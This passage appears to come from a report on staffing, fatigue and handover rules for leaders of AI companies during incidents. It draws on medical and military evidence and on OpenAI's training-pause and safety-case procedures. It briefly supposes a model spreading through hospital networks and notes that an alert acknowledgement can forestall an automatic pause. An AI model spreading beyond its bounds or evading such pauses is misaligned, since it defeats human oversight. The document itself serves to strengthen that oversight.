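Landrigan led both the first trial and the last, which seem to contradict each other, probably mainly because of workload. In ROSTERS, each doctor on the shorter schedule looked after an average of 8.8 patients, compared with 6.7 on the longer one. Once the researchers accounted for this, the difference in errors disappeared. Results also varied by hospital, with errors rising in three units, staying about the same in two and falling in one. The doctors were more alert on the shorter schedule, as Rahman and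 colleagues (2021) found in a companion study, but their units gave them too much to do.

The schedules compared in FIRST and iCOMPARE were more similar than they sound. Both had a limit of 80 hours a week and differed only in the length of shifts and the breaks between them. Basner and colleagues (2019) measured sleep in some of the iCOMPARE programmes and found an average of 6.85 hours a day under flexible rules and 7.03 under standard ones, a gap of about 11 minutes, which is too small to expect a change in patient deaths.

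Deaths are also a crude measure of doctors' errors, since nurses and senior doctors catch many mistakes before they do harm. In the 2004 trial, observers followed the doctors and recorded errors directly, which made it easier to detect a difference. That trial did not find a clear reduction in harm to patients either, though it was too small to rule one out.

Shorter shifts also mean more handovers. In the FIRST trial, surgeons with flexible hours were less likely than those with stricter limits to report leaving in the middle of an operation (7% compared with 13%) or handing over a patient with an active problem (32% compared with 46%). A strict limit could likewise interrupt a safety lead at a bad moment, after 14 hours spent tracing what a model did. It can be sensible to let someone run over briefly to finish a defined task if their replacement is already there.

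An organisation can make handovers safer. Starmer and colleagues (2014) introduced a programme called I-PASS in nine hospitals. It taught junior doctors to say how ill the patient is, summarise the case, list what needs to be done, and explain what might go wrong and how to respond. The doctor taking over then repeats the main points. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, although handovers took no longer. The researchers compared the hospitals before and after the change, without a control group, so other improvements may have contributed. But harm that doctors could not have prevented stayed the same, which suggests that the patients had not simply become healthier.

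The same five points would suit an AI incident. The outgoing lead would state how serious the incident is, what happened, which checks remain, what the model might do next and when to stop everything. The incoming lead would then explain it back. A rested person who has to repeat a tired colleague's theory may also notice that it no longer fits the evidence.

### How many people one seat needs

If a company wants someone awake and qualified to assess alarms at all times, it needs to cover 168 hours a week. With three shifts a day, half-hour overlaps at handover add 3 × 0.5 × 7 = 10.5 hours, for a total of 178.5. If each person works 60 hours a week, the company needs 178.5 ÷ 60 = 2.98, or three people.

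| People on the roster | Hours each | Shifts each | Hours each if one person falls ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.5 | 7 | 89 |
| 4 | 45 | 5 or 6 | 59.5 |
| 5 | 36 | 4 or 5 | 45 |

Three people can cover the role only by working every day, and the roster fails as soon as one of them is ill, so four is the realistic minimum for a crisis that lasts more than a week or two. The pilots' 28-day average of 47.5 hours a week also implies four. The team needs to be larger if its members have other work, as the Navy's watch officers did.

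Eight-hour shifts are safer than 12-hour shifts for watching alarms. The operators who drained the shuttle Columbia's oxygen in 1986 were 11 hours into their third 12-hour night shift in a row. Two 12-hour shifts a day would, however, reduce handovers from 21 a week to 14 and give people more days off. Each person should work the same hours for several weeks, since the body clock adjusts slowly.

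Few roles need this much cover. A chief executive can be asleep at 4 a.m. as long as someone with the authority to make the chief executive's decisions is reachable. Two people can share that duty by alternating nights if a duty officer handles most of the calls.

Sharing night calls has a large effect on sleep. If calls for the chief executive come at random, on average every second night, the chance of a week without a broken night is about 3%. If the duty officer handles four-fifths of the calls and a deputy covers half the nights, the chance rises to about 70%. These numbers are invented to illustrate why a leader with good discipline but no deputy will still sleep badly.

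Secrecy makes deputies harder to appoint. Suppose 20 people know a company's most sensitive secrets, and each has a 1% chance of leaking them in a year. The chance of at least one leak is about 18%, and adding five deputies would raise it to 22%. That is a real increase in risk, and for a few secrets it may be too large. The company can reduce it by choosing deputies who already have access, or by showing each one only what they need for the decisions they might have to take. It should do the security checks early, because a deputy who first sees the evidence on the night of the emergency will be little better prepared than an outsider.

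The objection that rivals won't rest is weaker against a roster than against a shorter working week, because a roster can cover the role for all 168 hours of the week while still letting each person sleep. A competitor whose leader works 100 hours a week still has 68 hours to cover. The company does give up the leader's personal involvement in every decision, which will sometimes be a loss. For example, a minister who trusts one executive may not want to talk to another. That executive can keep the relationship and take the minister's calls during the day, while a deputy handles decisions at night.

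### On-call arrangements in OpenAI's guidelines

The 30 minutes in OpenAI's rule start only when staff receive an alert. The company's monitoring tools may take up to 30 minutes to send one after detecting suspicious activity, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. A run could therefore continue for up to an hour after the first detection.

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI wants documents of this kind before it continues any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on its most advanced models, although it regards a full safety case as a long-term aim.

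Under OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines, training pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time, as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. The run therefore stops even if the person on call sleeps through the alarm. But someone half awake could prevent the pause by acknowledging the alert and then go back to sleep. A company could require a second person to confirm the acknowledgement, or keep restarting the countdown until someone records what they found.

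Before a run starts or continues, a second team member writes a report on the weaknesses of the safety case. Senior leaders then review it, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a research head or vice-president, and any of them can veto the run. One alert reviewer can therefore stop a mistake that tired colleagues have missed. If each of three reviewers had a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw, and their errors were independent, all three would miss it about 3% of the time. With one reviewer absent, the other two would both miss it 9% of the time. In practice, reviewers would probably share some blind spots, which would make both figures too low.

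卜's account does not mention who is on call, how long their shifts last, when staff should wake a senior leader or who holds a reviewer's veto while that person is asleep or ill. A review that goes ahead without one of its reviewers loses a check. But if every reviewer must take part, one sick executive can block a safe restart, and colleagues will press that person to join a call from bed. The company could give each reviewer a named deputy with the same veto, and hold reviews only in the daytime. Delaying a restart until morning costs money, but leaving the run paused overnight does no harm.

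Waking a leader makes sense when a decision cannot wait until morning, nobody on duty has the authority to make it, and no safe default exists. A model spreading through hospital networks could meet all three conditions. Where possible, it is better to give the duty officer that authority in advance, especially the authority to stop something.

### Who decides that a leader is unfit

Rosters deal with ordinary tiredness, but a leader may also develop a fever, lose a parent or become incoherent after more than a week of crisis work. An organisation needs to agree in advance on a fitness-for-duty rule that sets out when a person must hand over. The British government had no formal rule of this kind when the prime minister and several colleagues fell ill within days of each other in 2020.

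Since 2008, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has limited many workers at US nuclear plants to 16 hours of work in any 24 and 72 in any week. A plant must also assess a worker for fatigue if someone notices signs of impairment, if the worker reports being unfit, or after certain accidents. A trained assessor does this face to face, and after an accident the assessor cannot be anyone who directed the work. The plant may not conclude that a worker is fit merely because they have stayed within the hour limits.

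An AI company could adapt this by using triggers that do not depend on how the leader feels. One candidate is being awake for 18 hours, by which point performance has fallen to 75% of normal or less, according to Navy policy cited by GAO. Others are a week with less than six hours a night in bed, a fever, a sedating medicine, or concerns that two colleagues raise separately.

Triggers will sometimes be wrong. A daily check on 12 leaders that wrongly flags a fit person 5% of the time will produce about 25 false alarms in six weeks. The first response should therefore be mild, such as a meal, a night's sleep and a handover until morning. A limit on hours can trigger that response without anyone having to judge the leader's condition. The Navy also introduced a tool for rating how much each sailor's fatigue adds to the risk of an operation, described in Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain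 (DDG 56) Collision*. But GAO estimated that 38% of officers served under leaders who did not consider individual fatigue in routine operations, so someone other than the tired leader has to be responsible for the check.

A longer absence needs human judgment. An independent clinician can advise on health, and two or three board members can decide whether the leader should stay in the role. The deputy who would take over may report a concern but should have no vote, because they stand to gain power. The same rule applies to anyone in a dispute with the leader.

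### How authority passes and returns

Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, a president can sign a letter that makes the vice-president acting president, then sign another to take the powers back. Joe Biden handed over his powers for 85 minutes in November 2021 for a medical procedure under anaesthetic. If a president is unwilling or unable to sign, the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet can declare the president unfit, though this has never happened. A president who disputes the declaration gets the powers back unless two-thirds of each house of Congress votes against it.

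The amendment makes it easy for a leader to step aside but very hard for others to remove one. This protects against a coup but works poorly for exhaustion, because the person who most needs to hand over may not realise it. A company could add a middle step by letting the panel suspend a leader's authority for 24 hours on reasonable concern. Only the full board could extend the suspension, so a mistake by the panel alone would last no more than a day.

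At every handover, the company should record which powers pass, to whom and when, and tell everyone who might act on an order. Otherwise two people may give conflicting instructions. Authority should return at a set time, once the leader has slept and the deputy has briefed them, without requiring the deputy's consent.

Opponents of a chief executive could misuse such a rule to force them out. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, then reinstated him within five days after almost all the staff threatened to leave. The dispute was not about his health, but it showed how completely a contested removal can occupy an AI company. In a similar fight, opponents would be tempted to claim that the chief executive was too exhausted to think, and the claim would be hard to disprove.

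Several limits would make it harder to use the rule to oust a leader. The leader could choose the deputy in advance, with the board's approval, so that a suspension does not hand the company to a rival. During a short absence, the rule could bar the deputy from dismissing senior staff, selling assets or releasing a model, but it should always let the deputy stop a dangerous activity. The clinician should tell the board only whether the person is fit. An outside reviewer should examine every involuntary handover afterwards.

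A safety lead needs an extra safeguard, because an executive might call the lead exhausted to get rid of an objection. If the lead steps aside, the power to halt a run should pass to someone else on the safety team, along with any unresolved warnings.

Leaders may still refuse to follow a rule they agreed to before the crisis. The company can enforce part of the rule through its systems, for example by requiring a second signature on any restart approved by someone who has been on duty for 16 hours. In an emergency, a leader could override this by sending the board a written reason, much as wildfire commanders must justify long shifts. The chief executive can also practise handing over to the deputy for one ordinary weekend a month, so that the deputy finds out before a crisis which passwords, contacts and documents are missing.
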